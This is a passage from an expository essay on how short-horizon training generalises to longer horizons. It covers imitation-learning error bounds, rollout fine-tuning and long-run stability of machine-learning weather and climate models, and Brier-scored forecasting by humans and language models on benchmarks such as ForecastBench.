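For 100 steps and $\varepsilon=0.01$, this comes to about 50. If the car recovered immediately from every mistake, it would be 1. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) credits Ross and Bagnell (2010) with showing that this quadratic growth can happen, even in a system with only three states.

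In 2011, Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger as a remedy. Developers let the learner act, ask the expert what they would have done in each state it reached, add the answers to the training data and train again. This gives the learner examples of how to recover from its own mistakes. Its losses then grow only in proportion to $H$, provided that the expert could recover from any single wrong action with little added loss. If one wrong action can ruin the whole run, as when a car leaves a mountain road, the guarantee is no better than before. The method also needs an expert to comment on every run, which becomes expensive when each run takes months.

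Foster and colleagues argue that recordings alone can be enough. They analyse behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises the model according to how little probability it gave to the expert's action. Language models train on text with the same loss. Consider an expert who always takes the same action in the same state. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner's expected total reward falls short of the expert's by at most

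$$8R\,\frac{\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here $R$ is the highest total reward for one run, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that the training algorithm chooses among, and $n$ is the number of recorded runs. $H$ does not appear. For example, with a million candidate policies, 10,000 recorded runs and $\delta=0.01$, the shortfall is at most about 1.5% of the maximum reward, whether a run has 100 steps or 100,000. (A neural network has vastly more possible settings than that.)

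The proof uses the probability that the learner and the expert disagree anywhere in a run, rather than at a single step. They follow the same path until their first disagreement, so this probability is the same whichever of them is in control. The error bound therefore does not grow in moving from the expert's states to the learner's. In a run that contains a disagreement, the learner does worse than the expert by at most $R$, and training with the logarithmic loss keeps such runs rare. In effect, longer recordings contain more examples, so the error per step falls as the number of steps rises.

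The bound can still depend on the horizon $H$ through its other terms. If the system earns up to one point at every step instead of a single reward for the whole run, $R$ equals $H$ and the bound on the shortfall grows linearly with $H$. Foster and colleagues prove that no method can improve on linear growth in general, even if it can consult the expert. If the policy uses a separate rule at each step, $\ln|\Pi|$ grows with $H$ too, and with rewards at every step the growth is quadratic again. Neural networks usually avoid this by applying the same weights at every step. An expert who sometimes acts at random is harder to copy, and with rewards at every step the number of recordings needed can grow with the square of $H$.

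Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated two-legged walker and on the Atari game *BeamRider*. They varied the length of the runs and scaled the total reward to the same range. The shortfall did not grow with the length of the run, and it shrank slightly in *BeamRider*. Simplified experiments with text generation gave broadly similar but less clear results.

The main guarantee assumes that the expert's policy is among the candidates. Real models may not satisfy this assumption, which is much like the condition under which Somalwar and colleagues found iteration to be best. Foster and colleagues accept that behaviour cloning is probably sometimes unstable in practice, and that expert feedback may help for reasons their bound leaves out.

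Their result also concerns a different saving from the one Christiano hoped for, because each of the $n$ recordings in the formula is a complete run of $H$ steps. A developer who wants to copy how an expert manages year-long projects may need no more recordings than for day-long ones, but each recording must still cover the whole year.

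## Fine-tuning a short-range predictor on longer rollouts

Christiano thought that moderate fine-tuning could greatly improve a 1-day predictor's forecasts at 10 or 100 days. The best-documented similar case is weather forecasting. Developers train a one-step predictor, usually with a step of 6 or 24 hours, fine-tune it on rollouts lasting up to a few days, and then use it for forecasts of ten days or more.

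Weather is well suited to this kind of fine-tuning because long sequences of training data already exist. Most developers train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) made by combining old observations with a physical model. The open questions are how much computing the longer training needs and how much it helps.

### From one step to twelve

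FastNet, a model from Britain's Met Office and the Alan Turing Institute, takes in the temperature, wind, humidity and pressure around the globe and predicts how they will change over the next six hours. Daub, Dunstan and colleagues (2025), in *Technical overview and architecture of the FastNet Machine Learning weather prediction model*, describe how they trained it. They began with single steps. Then they let the model take two steps, the second from its own output, and scored both. After one pass through the data they moved on to three steps, and so on up to twelve, or three days. Leaving out the weights given to different variables, the error they minimised for a rollout of $T$ steps is

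$$\mathcal{L}_T=\frac1T\sum_{k=1}^{T}\left\|f^{k}(x_0)-x_k\right\|^2,$$

where $f^{k}(x_0)$ is the model's output after $k$ steps and $x_k$ is the recorded weather at that time. The adjustments to the weights were far smaller than in the first stage, so that the model would not lose what it had learned. GraphCast, an earlier model that strongly influenced FastNet's design, went through the same two stages.

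Other teams lengthen the rollout on different schedules. *Learning to Advect* (Pereira, Gaudreault et al., 2026) trained the Canadian model PARADIS on rollouts of 12, 24, 36, 48, 60 and 72 hours, with 1,000 updates at each length. *AIFS-SUBS* (Schloer, Tietsche et al., 2026), from ECMWF, went straight from one daily step to three. *(Sparse) Attention to the Details* (Zhdanov, Lucic et al., 2026) trained MOSAIC on 1, 2, 4, 8 and then 12 steps. *Tyche* (Xu, Gao et al., 2026) stopped at two six-hour steps and scored only the last state.

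| Model | One-step training | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning as a share of one-step training | Longest rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARADIS | 260,000 updates | 6,000 updates | 2.3% | 12 steps of 6 hours |
| FastNet (1° grid) | 100 passes through the data | 11 passes | 11% | 12 steps of 6 hours |
| AIFS-SUBS | 300,000 updates | 50,000 updates | 17% | 3 steps of 24 hours |
| MOSAIC | 250,000 updates | 60,000 updates | 24% | 12 steps |

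MOSAIC's share is a little too high, since its fine-tuning includes a stage of single steps. Counting updates understates the computation fine-tuning takes, because one update on a 12-step rollout runs the model 12 times. PARADIS's six fine-tuning stages add up to 42,000 model steps, or 16% of the 260,000 in its first stage of training. Pereira and colleagues report a similar share of computing time, about 17%. FastNet's 11 fine-tuning passes took 76 hours, while its 100 passes of one-step training took 54.

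### Tracing errors back through a rollout

The training algorithm works backwards through the calculation to find how each weight contributed to an error. This requires storing the intermediate results from every layer of the network at every step of the rollout, so memory use grows in proportion to the rollout's length. In *Nipping the Butterfly Effect in the Bud*, Cai and Lin (2026) had to halve the number of examples they processed at once, from 32 to 16, to train on even two steps.

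Long rollouts also make training unstable. Schloer and colleagues note that the correction signal tends to vanish or explode as it passes back through many steps. Each step back multiplies the signal by the model's sensitivity to its input, and this same sensitivity makes errors grow or shrink as the rollout moves forward.

The case of two steps shows what the cheaper methods leave out. Let $\theta$ stand for the weights, $\hat{x}_1$ for the output of the first step, and $J$ for the sensitivity of the second step's output to its input. The effect of a small change in the weights on the final forecast is

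$$\frac{\partial \hat{x}_2}{\partial\theta}=\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta}(\hat{x}_1)+J(\hat{x}_1)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta}(x_0).$$

The first term, the effect through the second step, trains the model to cope with an imperfect input. The second term, the effect through the first step, trains it to produce an output from which it can predict the next step accurately.

In the "pushforward trick", developers run the whole rollout but backpropagate the error through only its last step, so training needs no more memory than a single step would. Zhdanov and colleagues trained MOSAIC this way.

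A replay buffer also saves the time spent running the earlier steps. Developers store the model's past outputs, draw one at random, run the model one step from there and score the result. The stored state may already be many steps into a forecast. *FuXiWeather2* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used stored forecasts to train a system that repeatedly combines its own six-hour forecast with new observations. The system needed more than ten cycles to settle when it started from an empty atmosphere, which made training slow. Starting from the stored forecasts made it possible to train on four to six cycles.

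Cai and Lin's own method, Self-Output Fine-Tuning (SOFT), is simpler still. A frozen copy of the one-step model makes a forecast from the previous state, and a second, trainable copy learns to predict the true next state from that forecast. The trainable copy is therefore exposed only to first-step errors, and training never backpropagates through more than one step.

Microsoft fine-tuned its model Aurora using a replay buffer, the pushforward trick and low-rank adaptation. Low-rank adaptation keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. For a layer with a 1,000-by-1,000 grid of weights, for example, the addition could be the product of a 1,000-by-8 grid and an 8-by-1,000 grid, so only 16,000 numbers need training instead of a million. This reduces the memory needed for the updates but doesn't shorten the chain of steps.

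### How much the error falls

Cai and Lin compared several of these methods with the one-step model they started from. They first trained Aurora for 400 passes on regional data, scoring only single steps, and then gave each method another 50 passes, or 12.5% as many. For the region around Taiwan, these are the reductions in average absolute error seven days ahead:

| Method | Temperature near the ground | Wind near the ground | Temperature at about 1.5 km | Pressure pattern at about 5.5 km |
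|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step rollout | 4% | 7% | 6% | 6% |
| Replay buffer | 10% | 10% | 10% | 11% |
| Random noise added to the inputs | 11% | 11% | 10% | 9% |
| SOFT | 14% | 12% | 14% | 12% |

In this region, random noise worked nearly as well as the model's own errors, which suggests that much of the gain came from a general tolerance of imperfect inputs. In Europe, however, noise made the forecast of temperature at 1.5 km about 6% worse than the one-step model's, and the replay buffer beat SOFT on all four measures. So the ranking of the methods is not settled, although rollouts, replay and SOFT each beat the one-step model on all four measures in all three regions that Cai and Lin tried. They also limited their rollouts to two steps, so their results are weak evidence of how a schedule as long as FastNet's would have done.

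Cai and Lin offer an explanation for why such short training improves forecasts a week ahead. They trained a classifier to distinguish real weather states from the model's one-step forecasts. The two looked alike to an expert, but the classifier was right nearly 100% of the time. The model's first output therefore already differs from the training data. Training on that output removes part of the difference, and the improvement carries through the rest of the rollout.

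They also applied SOFT to their own reconstruction of Pangu-Weather, a model from Huawei. The seven-day error in temperature at 1.5 km fell by 59%. But near the ground the average temperature error fell only from 29 degrees to 28, so the starting model had broken down at this range and fine-tuning did not fix it.

A 12–14% cut in error lengthens a weather forecast only a little. PARADIS's error in the large-scale pressure pattern grows by about 23% a day between day 5 and day 10. If errors around Taiwan grew at a similar rate, SOFT's forecast at seven days would be about as accurate as the one-step model's at a little under six and a half days. This conversion is rough because the two studies use different models, regions and error measures. Christiano had in mind horizons ten or a hundred times as long. Still, the gains reach well past the rollout lengths used in fine-tuning. Daub and colleagues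 found lower errors at six and ten days after training on rollouts of less than two days, which is a modest case of horizon generalisation.

### Where longer rollouts stop helping

Daub and colleagues measured FastNet's error after each stage. On the 1° grid, forecasts for three days and beyond improved until the training rollouts reached about seven steps, or 42 hours. After that, the errors levelled off or rose. The six-hour forecast got slightly worse as the rollouts lengthened, and so did the one-day forecast once they passed about five steps. A version on a finer grid was still improving when they stopped training it, at about the same rollout length.

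FastNet's advantage over the Met Office's physics-based model was generally largest around 48 hours, close to the end of the span used in fine-tuning. Daub and colleagues attribute this to the training objective, which scored the model's forecasts at about those lead times.

They also review earlier findings. Ryan Keisler's model, on a similarly coarse grid, improved with training rollouts of up to twelve six-hour steps, but four steps brought most of the benefit. ArchesWeather, which forecasts in daily steps, improved with rollouts of up to four days. Schloer and colleagues tried several rollout lengths for AIFS-SUBS and found no improvement beyond three daily steps, although the model is built to forecast up to six weeks ahead.

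These limits range from three to twelve steps, but only from just under two to four days. Daub and colleagues suggest that the useful range may depend on the length of the model's step as well as on lead time. But the narrower spread in days is what one would expect if the limit came mainly from how uncertain the atmosphere's state becomes after a few days.

### Why squared error blurs a forecast

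Suppose a storm is equally likely to hit town A or town B tomorrow, and will drop 10 mm of rain on the town it hits and none on the other. A forecaster who picks one town is right half the time. The other half, the forecast is off by 10 mm in both towns, for a total squared error of 200, so the average is 100. A forecaster who predicts 5 mm for both towns is always off by 5 mm in each, for a total of 50. The second forecast has half the average squared error, even though it describes weather that will not occur. Meteorologists call the problem with the first forecast the double penalty, because a misplaced storm counts as an error both where it was forecast and where it hit.

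In general, if a quantity has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ given everything the model knows, the expected squared error of a forecast $\hat{x}$ is

$$\sigma^2+(\hat{x}-\mu)^2.$$

Under squared error, the best single forecast is the mean of all possible outcomes. A realistic outcome drawn at random has an expected squared error of $2\sigma^2$, twice the minimum of $\sigma^2$, the variance of the outcomes. Training on absolute error, as Cai and Lin did, has a similar effect. The best forecast is then the median, which entirely leaves out a storm that has a small chance of hitting each of several towns.

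The possible outcomes six hours ahead are close together, so their average still looks like real weather. By three days ahead they have spread out, and their average is smooth. A model fine-tuned on three-day rollouts can therefore lower its error by smoothing its forecasts. The same weights produce every step, so some of that smoothing affects the first step too, which is consistent with the slight worsening of FastNet's six-hour forecasts. Daub and colleagues compared the amount of detail in FastNet's forecasts with that in the real weather, at scales of 200 to 2,000 km. The mismatch grew with each stage of fine-tuning, and grew much faster from about the stage when the error stopped falling. They conclude that blurring improves the score up to a point, after which the forecasts lose detail without becoming more accurate.

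This makes comparisons of average error at long lead times hard to interpret. Pereira and colleagues report several models' typical error in forecasting the large-scale pressure pattern ten days ahead in 2020. The error is 634 for FuXi, which smooths its forecasts heavily after about day five, and 748 for PARADIS, which keeps more of the natural variation. A single forecast from GenCast, a model built to produce realistic weather, has an error of 843, which is worse than the 823 from forecasting the usual weather for the time of year.

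Part of the gain from rollout fine-tuning could therefore come from smoothing, but Cai and Lin's results offer some evidence that not all of it does. They also measured the statistical distance between the forecasts, taken together, and real weather states, which unrealistic smoothness should increase. For seven-day forecasts around Taiwan, this distance fell from 1.11 for the one-step model to 0.84 with rollouts and 0.74 with SOFT. But they calculated it with part of their own regional forecasting model, so it may miss kinds of blurring that model is insensitive to.

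### Scoring an ensemble instead

Blurring arises because a model that gives only one answer has no way to express uncertainty except by averaging. An ensemble model gives several. It takes random numbers as an extra input, and each draw produces a different forecast, called a member. Developers then score the members together, commonly with a version of the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). With two members $x_1$ and $x_2$ and a recorded outcome $y$, the version that Zhdanov and colleagues use comes to

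$$\tfrac12\left(|x_1-y|+|x_2-y|\right)-\tfrac12|x_1-x_2|,$$

and lower is better. The first part penalises members for being far from the outcome. The second rewards them for differing from each other.

Suppose the rain in town A will be 0 or 10 mm with equal chances. If both members predict 5 mm, the first part of the score is always 5 and the second is zero, so the score is 5. If each member is independently 0 or 10 mm, the members' average distance from the outcome is still 5, but they also differ from each other by 5 on average, and subtracting half of that lowers the score to 2.5. The realistic ensemble now scores better than the blurred one. Spreading the members too widely worsens the score, because the first part then grows faster than the second.

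Zhdanov and colleagues measured how much energy one-day wind forecasts retained at the finest scale their grid could represent. MOSAIC's ensemble members kept 97% of the energy in the real patterns. Two models trained to give a single answer, Stormer and a version of ArchesWeather, kept 24% and 47%. Someone who wants a low squared error can still average MOSAIC's members. Ten days ahead, that average had an error of 624 in the large-scale pressure pattern, compared with 694 for the same ArchesWeather model. The models also differ in design, so the scoring rule may not account for the whole difference.

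However, developers apply the score to each place separately, so it does not distinguish a member with one storm from a member with rain in both towns or in neither, as long as each town's chances are right. Whether the members look like possible weather depends partly on how randomness enters the model. In MOSAIC, each random draw changes the calculation for the whole globe, which helps make forecasts in different places consistent with each other.

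Blurring can't fully explain why longer rollouts stop helping, because the same thing happens in ensemble training. Schloer and colleagues trained AIFS-SUBS with four members and a CRPS-type score, and still found no benefit from rollouts beyond three days. The reason may be that the recorded weather becomes a poor training target. By the third day the model's state differs from the real one, and even the real atmosphere, if it started from the model's state, would not produce the recorded weather. Scoring the model against the record trains it to correct its typical mistakes, such as a steady drift towards warmth, but once most of the error comes from chaos, there is little pattern left to correct.

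DAgger does not have this difficulty, because its expert gives the correct action for the state the learner reached. ERA5 covers only weather that happened, so it does not contain what would follow a state that occurred only in the model's forecast. A developer could generate that target by running a physics-based simulator from the model's state, but the model would then also learn the simulator's errors.

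## Weather models run far past the range they were trained on

Rollout fine-tuning improved forecasts about a week ahead. A rollout can also continue for years, hundreds of times past the model's training horizon. In *Can AI weather models predict beyond two weeks?*, Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) started nine models from the weather of 1 January 2021 and ran each for two years, which takes 2,920 steps at six hours per step.

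### Three ways for a long run to fail

Lehmann and colleagues distinguish three kinds of failure. In a blow-up, the highest or lowest value anywhere on the globe starts to grow exponentially. In drift, the forecast moves away from realistic values without blowing up. A run has lost its seasons when, for at least 45 days, its patterns wider than 5,000 km stay far outside the range recorded for that time of year. They have no separate test for drift, but the test for seasons catches some of it.

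They checked up to nine variables in each model. This is how many days passed before the first variable failed:

| Model | First blow-up | First loss of seasons |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | none in 730 days | none |
| SFNO | none | none |
| DLESyM | none | none |
| Pangu-Weather | none | 181 |
| GraphCast | 274 | 107 |
| GenCast | 71 | 79 |
| AIFS | 16 | 377 |
| FuXi | 10 | 56 |
| FourCastNet | 8 | 60 |

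GraphCast's variables blew up between day 274 and day 470. All four of FourCastNet's variables blew up within 9 days. Pangu-Weather stayed within bounds but settled into a state that no longer changed with the seasons. In AIFS, six of the nine variables never blew up. Its large-scale patterns kept following the seasons for a year after the first local blow-up, so a global average could have looked normal.

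Model size does not explain the ranking. The smallest model, DLESyM (3.5 million parameters), stayed stable, while the largest, FuXi (4.7 billion), became unstable.

Aurora and SFNO had one weakness, humidity at a height of about 16 km. When Lehmann and colleagues repeated the runs from five starting points, it stopped following the seasons after roughly a year in both models. The training data may be part of the cause. Schloer and colleagues found that training on ERA5's humidity at such heights made their own forecasts worse, so they left it out of AIFS-SUBS.

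### Removing noise or amplifying it

In GraphCast and AIFS, the instability began in the smallest patterns and spread to larger ones. Lehmann and colleagues propose that stable models remove small-scale noise from their inputs, while unstable ones amplify it.

Ordinary forecast scores could easily fail to show the difference, because this noise compounds like any other rollout error. If each step enlarges it by 1%, it grows by about half over a ten-day forecast and about 4 trillion-fold over 2,920 steps.

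To test the idea, Lehmann and colleagues added random noise to the starting weather, as large as each variable's normal variation, and compared the result with a clean run. In GraphCast, the gap between the two runs soon grew exponentially. In Aurora, SFNO and Pangu-Weather it levelled off, and AIFS gave mixed results. Pangu-Weather reduced the noise but ended up with unrealistic weather. Aurora and SFNO turned the noisy input into realistic weather, though not the same weather as in the clean run, so the gap shrank as they removed the noise and then widened as the runs diverged.

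A good model of a chaotic system should behave this way, shrinking differences that could not occur in real weather and letting realistic ones grow. A single Lipschitz constant does not distinguish between the two because it measures only worst-case growth.

With ten times as much noise, SFNO's runs diverged but Aurora's still recovered. Even when started from a picture of a cat instead of weather data, Aurora produced realistic weather after about 50 steps.

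But noise removal can't be the whole explanation, because DLESyM rapidly amplified the added noise yet stayed stable for two years. Lehmann and colleagues suggest it may amplify noise because it is small. Its forecasts are also extremely smooth, and their temperatures near the ground have only about 3% of the small-scale energy of real ones.

### Replaying the past, or reading the calendar

A model could also stay realistic for years by replaying stretches of its training data. Lehmann and colleagues looked for this in Aurora and SFNO. Five runs from different random noise all produced different weather. For each state in a year-long run, they also measured the distances to the closest and second-closest training states from the same time of year. They counted a state as memorised if the first distance was at most half the second. The two distances were nearly equal throughout the run, so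 no state met this threshold.

This is good evidence against exact copying but weaker evidence against a loose replay, because weather changes gradually and the recorded states just before and after a copied one could match almost as closely.

Another experiment shows that the seasons in Aurora and AIFS come from the date the models are given. The researchers gave both models the weather of 1 January but entered the date as 1 June. Within days, both had moved to weather typical of June. When the researchers held the date fixed, the seasons stopped. A real January atmosphere under June sunlight would also change, but cold ground and oceans would slow the change for weeks. The models seem to have learned what weather goes with a date better than how one season turns into the next. Pangu-Weather receives no date, which probably explains why it lost its seasons.

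This shortcut works because the calendar repeats and the model always receives the date as an input. Someone forecasting a company's next five years has no input that reliable.

### Which design choices mattered

Lehmann and colleagues then trained small versions of Aurora from scratch, changing one thing at a time. Most changes made no difference to stability. The model still ran stably and kept its seasons when they changed how the network divides up the globe or how it rescales its internal values, cut the number of atmospheric levels from 13 to 3, or removed the maps of land, soil and terrain.

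Without the date, the model remained stable but produced no seasons. A smaller network, with 21 million parameters instead of 113 million, also failed to produce a realistic seasonal cycle, so some minimum size seems necessary, at least in this design.

The researchers also suspected that climate models are more stable because they use coarser grids and sometimes take longer steps. They trained four versions, combining grids of 0.25° and 1.5° with steps of 6 and 24 hours. All four ran for four years without blowing up, so neither a coarse grid nor a long step was necessary for stability. But near-ground temperature stayed seasonal for all four years only in the two versions with 24-hour steps. With 6-hour steps, it stayed seasonal for 381 days on the fine grid and 244 on the coarse one. The version with the coarse grid and 24-hour step had the most accurate seasonal cycle. The fine-grid versions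 gradually built up too much small-scale detail, and did so faster with the 24-hour step.

During training, the one-step error fell steadily, but the accuracy of the seasonal cycle over four years varied a lot from one checkpoint (a saved version of the model) to the next. The two were only moderately correlated. These experiments cover one family of networks, so they don't explain why GraphCast, which has a different design, fails.

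### Runs of decades and centuries

Climate researchers have run models for much longer. Watt-Meyer, Henn and colleagues (2024) trained ACE2 to predict only two six-hour steps ahead, then ran it for 1,000 years, or about 1.5 million steps. They saw no sign of growing errors, and the average climate was nearly identical from one century to the next. ACE2 uses SFNO's network design, with added rules that keep the total mass of dry air exactly constant and balance the moisture budget.

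It does not forecast weather especially well. Its five-day temperature forecasts are about as accurate as GraphCast's six-and-a-half-day forecasts. Yet GraphCast becomes unstable within about a year, so anyone choosing between the two by short-range accuracy would have picked the wrong model for a long run.

NeuralGCM, from Google, combines a conventional solver for the physics of large-scale air flow with a neural network for smaller processes such as cloud formation. In *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate*, Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues (2023) trained the versions they used for long runs on rollouts of up to three days. Of 37 runs with different starting dates, 35 stayed stable for two years. On a coarser grid, 22 of 37 stayed stable for 40 years and tracked the observed rise in global temperature. *Neural general circulation models optimized to predict satellite-based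 precipitation observations* (2024) describes a later version that completed 20-year runs from all 37 starting dates.

Kochkov and colleagues call their results strong evidence that learning to predict short-term weather is an effective way to tune a climate model. They still expect to need other training methods for processes that barely affect the weather over a few days, such as how clouds respond to warming.

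Two features of these runs make them less impressive as examples of generalisation to longer horizons. First, the researchers supplied the sea surface temperatures throughout. In the runs that reproduced past decades, they used observed temperatures, which largely determine the trend in global air temperature.

Second, Watt-Meyer and colleagues chose the checkpoint that did best in long runs over 1940–2000, not the one with the lowest short-range error. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate*, report that the checkpoint with the lowest short-range error may not have the most accurate climate, and they recommend selecting models by long runs. Even repeated training on the same data can give different results. One of four copies of ACE2 trained this way was much worse than the others at reproducing year-to-year changes.

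ACE2 learned almost entirely from training over a 12-hour horizon. The researchers also scored it on runs of many years and used those scores to pick a version that did well, so its training horizon was arguably decades. But this long-range feedback was very sparse. Choosing the best of 50 checkpoints, for example, conveys less than 6 bits of information.

*SamudrACE* (2025) joins ACE2 to a learned model of the ocean, which removes the need to supply sea temperatures. The pair runs stably for centuries and produces its own El Niño events, the irregular warmings of the tropical Pacific. Their strength is realistic, although Beucler and colleagues note that the events' three-year rhythm is too pronounced. The training data came from a 200-year simulation by a physics-based model.

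### Plausible weather and correct forecasts

None of these runs can predict the weather on a given day years ahead. Watt-Meyer and colleagues did not expect events in ACE2's ten-year run to coincide with real ones, so they compared statistics, and found tropical cyclones in the right regions but about 28% too many. Lehmann and colleagues did the same with the first four years of ten-year runs of Aurora, SFNO and DLESyM. Hot extremes occurred 0.7 to 1.1 times as often as in the real record, depending on the model and region, and were usually too rare.

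A perfectly realistic run would score badly as a forecast because squared error favours the average over any single realistic outcome. Beucler and colleagues cite a benchmark on which weather models, after about ten days, often did worse than simply predicting the usual weather for the season.

Forecasts of weekly averages retain some skill two to six weeks ahead because of slow influences such as ocean temperatures and the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a region of storms that moves eastward around the tropics over several weeks. Schloer and colleagues compared AIFS-SUBS with ECMWF's physics-based model over five years withheld from training. The two models had about equal overall skill in weeks two to six. For the storm component of the Madden–Julian Oscillation, AIFS-SUBS forecasts stayed useful for 33 days, compared with 25 for the physics-based model.

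They also entered a version trained only on ERA5 in the AI Weather Quest, a competition in which teams forecast weather that has not happened yet. Each week, the teams gave the probabilities that temperature, pressure and rainfall would be in each fifth of their historical range. Over 29 weeks from August 2025, this version scored slightly higher on average than the physics-based model when forecasting three and four weeks ahead, but the difference was too small to settle which is better. For temperature alone, the physics-based model did best. Schloer and colleagues also ranked their model ahead of FuXi-S2S, another learned model, which Beucler and colleagues rank first among largely data-driven entries. Six months of weekly forecasts is a short test, so the rankings may well change.

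This is real forecasting skill at ranges at least ten times as long as the three-day rollouts used in fine-tuning. But the model was helped by a 24-hour step, which cut a six-week forecast from 168 steps to 42. The researchers also ran it from similar dates in each of the previous 20 years to find out what it usually predicts for that season. They then judged each new forecast against that, so any bias that recurs every year cancels out. Someone forecasting a one-off event has no such set of earlier cases. AIFS-SUBS has no ocean model, and by weeks five and six its temperature forecasts in the tropics were notably worse than the physics-based model's.

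### Climates warmer than the training data

A long run may also take a model into conditions that its training data never contained. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared eight AI models, nearly all trained only on data up to 2014. Given the observed sea temperatures, NeuralGCM and several others reproduced the stronger warming of 2015–2024, but three models, including a version of ACE2, underestimated it. When the researchers made the sea uniformly 2 or 4 °C warmer, the models' predictions diverged. Kochkov and colleagues had already found that NeuralGCM responded in some of the expected ways to 1 or 2 °C of extra ocean warming but went wrong at 4 °C.

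Henn and colleagues did not give the models carbon dioxide levels as an input, because earlier experience had shown that a model can infer the date from the steady rise in carbon dioxide and learn when particular El Niños happened.

Carbon dioxide causes another problem because it rises together with sea temperature in the historical data, so a model trained on six-hour changes has little basis for separating their effects. Watt-Meyer and colleagues held carbon dioxide at its 1940 level in ACE2 while letting the sea warm as it did historically. Much of the warming near the ground disappeared, although the warmer sea alone should have produced most of it.

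Beucler and colleagues describe a version of ACE2 trained on a wider range of climates, simulated with one, two and four times today's carbon dioxide. The model correctly reproduced a climate with three times as much, including the heaviest rainfall. But when researchers suddenly quadrupled carbon dioxide, the model's atmosphere reached the fully warmed state in about 90 days, long before the ocean could have warmed. In all its training examples, the climate had already adjusted to the carbon dioxide level.

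The researchers then added simulations in which carbon dioxide and sea temperature varied independently. The new version separated their effects much better, with about 25% fewer training examples than either earlier version. The added simulations helped because they contained new combinations of conditions. However, they came from a physics-based simulator, and nobody has a comparably trustworthy simulator of a company or a city's crime rate.

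## Forecasting events months and years ahead

Nobody has a simulator that steps a government or a company forward one week at a time, so people who forecast human affairs usually answer a question directly, such as whether a particular minister will leave office by the end of 2028. The horizon here is the lead time, and the forecast is a probability rather than a predicted state.

### Scoring a probability

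Most researchers score such forecasts with the Brier score,

$$(f-o)^2,$$

where $f$ is the probability that the forecaster gave, and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and anyone can get 0.25 by always answering 50%. If the true probability is $p$, the expected score is

$$p(1-p)+(f-p)^2.$$

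The second term is zero when $f=p$, so forecasters do best by giving the probability they believe. No forecaster can avoid the first term, which is small for events that are very likely or very unlikely. If only 5% of the events in a set happen, a forecaster who answers 5% every time scores about 0.05 without any skill at telling which ones will happen. Researchers therefore compare forecasters on the same questions, or with the base rate, which is how often events of that kind happen.

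A forecast about the state of the world in 2036 can't be given a Brier score until 2036. Luke Muehlhauser (2019), in Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, noted that every well-designed study of ten-year forecasts would take at least ten years to give results. Asking more questions helps less than it might seem, because one war or recession can determine the answers to hundreds of them.

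### Turning a monthly forecast into a two-year one

A forecaster could try to extend a short forecast, much as a rollout extends a one-step predictor. Suppose the minister has a 10% chance of leaving in any given month. The chance that she is still in office after 24 months is $0.9^{24}$, or 8%, so the chance that she leaves within two years is 92%. If the monthly chance varies, the formula is

$$1-\prod_{t=1}^{24}(1-p_t),$$

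where $p_t$ is her chance of leaving in month $t$ if she has not left before then. With a monthly chance of 10% until an election six months away and 2% afterwards, the two-year figure falls to 63%.

Uncertainty about the rate matters just as much. Suppose the minister is either secure, with a 1% monthly chance of leaving, or in trouble, with a 19% chance, and the forecaster thinks the two equally likely. The forecast for next month is still 10%. But over two years a secure minister has a 21% chance of leaving and a troubled one a 99% chance, which average to 60%. The constant-rate calculation is wrong because it ignores what the forecaster would learn from each month the minister stays. If she is still there after a year, she is probably secure, and her chance of leaving in the following month is only about 2.5%.

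A developer who tested only monthly forecasts would barely notice the problem. If half of all ministers are secure and half are in trouble, a forecast of 10% for every minister is perfectly calibrated for the first month, because one in ten does leave. Its average Brier score is 0.090, and a forecaster who could tell the two groups apart would score 0.082. Over two years, the forecaster who answers 92% for everyone scores 0.34, which is worse than always answering 50%. The forecaster who can tell the groups apart scores 0.09.

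### Language models at longer lead times

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that gives new questions to language models every two weeks. Some come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The rest are about regularly updated datasets, for example whether a measure of expected inflation will be higher on a later date than it is now. For each dataset question, forecasters give eight probabilities, for dates 7, 30, 90, 180 and 365 days ahead and 3, 5 and 10 years ahead.

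The human comparison group includes superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, who answered in July 2024. By October 2026, the longest fixed lead time to have come due is therefore one year, though a market question from the same round could have taken a little over two years to resolve. The three-year forecasts come due in July 2027 and the ten-year ones in 2034.

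Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that in October 2025 the best language model on ForecastBench, GPT-4.5, had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for the superforecasters. They projected that models would catch up in late 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters by July 2026.

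This is a real achievement, but mostly at short range. A system enters the main leaderboard 50 days after its first forecasts, when only its 7-day and 30-day dataset forecasts have resolved. On a preliminary leaderboard, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters. Systems usually enter the preliminary leaderboard after about ten days, so their first rankings on it depend entirely on forecasts made a week ahead. Good Judgment also objects in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* that the resolved questions are mostly short-range, though the company sells superforecasters' work and so has an interest in the matter.

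The superforecasters and the newer AI systems also answered different questions, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time and plans a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes a tournament in which professional forecasters and bots made forecasts over the same period, and the professionals finished ahead. The tournament had 297 scored questions, with lead times of less than five months.

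These rankings don't show how a model's accuracy changes with lead time, but *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) plots Brier scores against the time left before an event resolves. Both language models and market prices generally became more accurate as the event approached. Some models were more accurate than the market at longer lead times, but in the final hours market prices reflected breaking news faster and were more accurate than the models.

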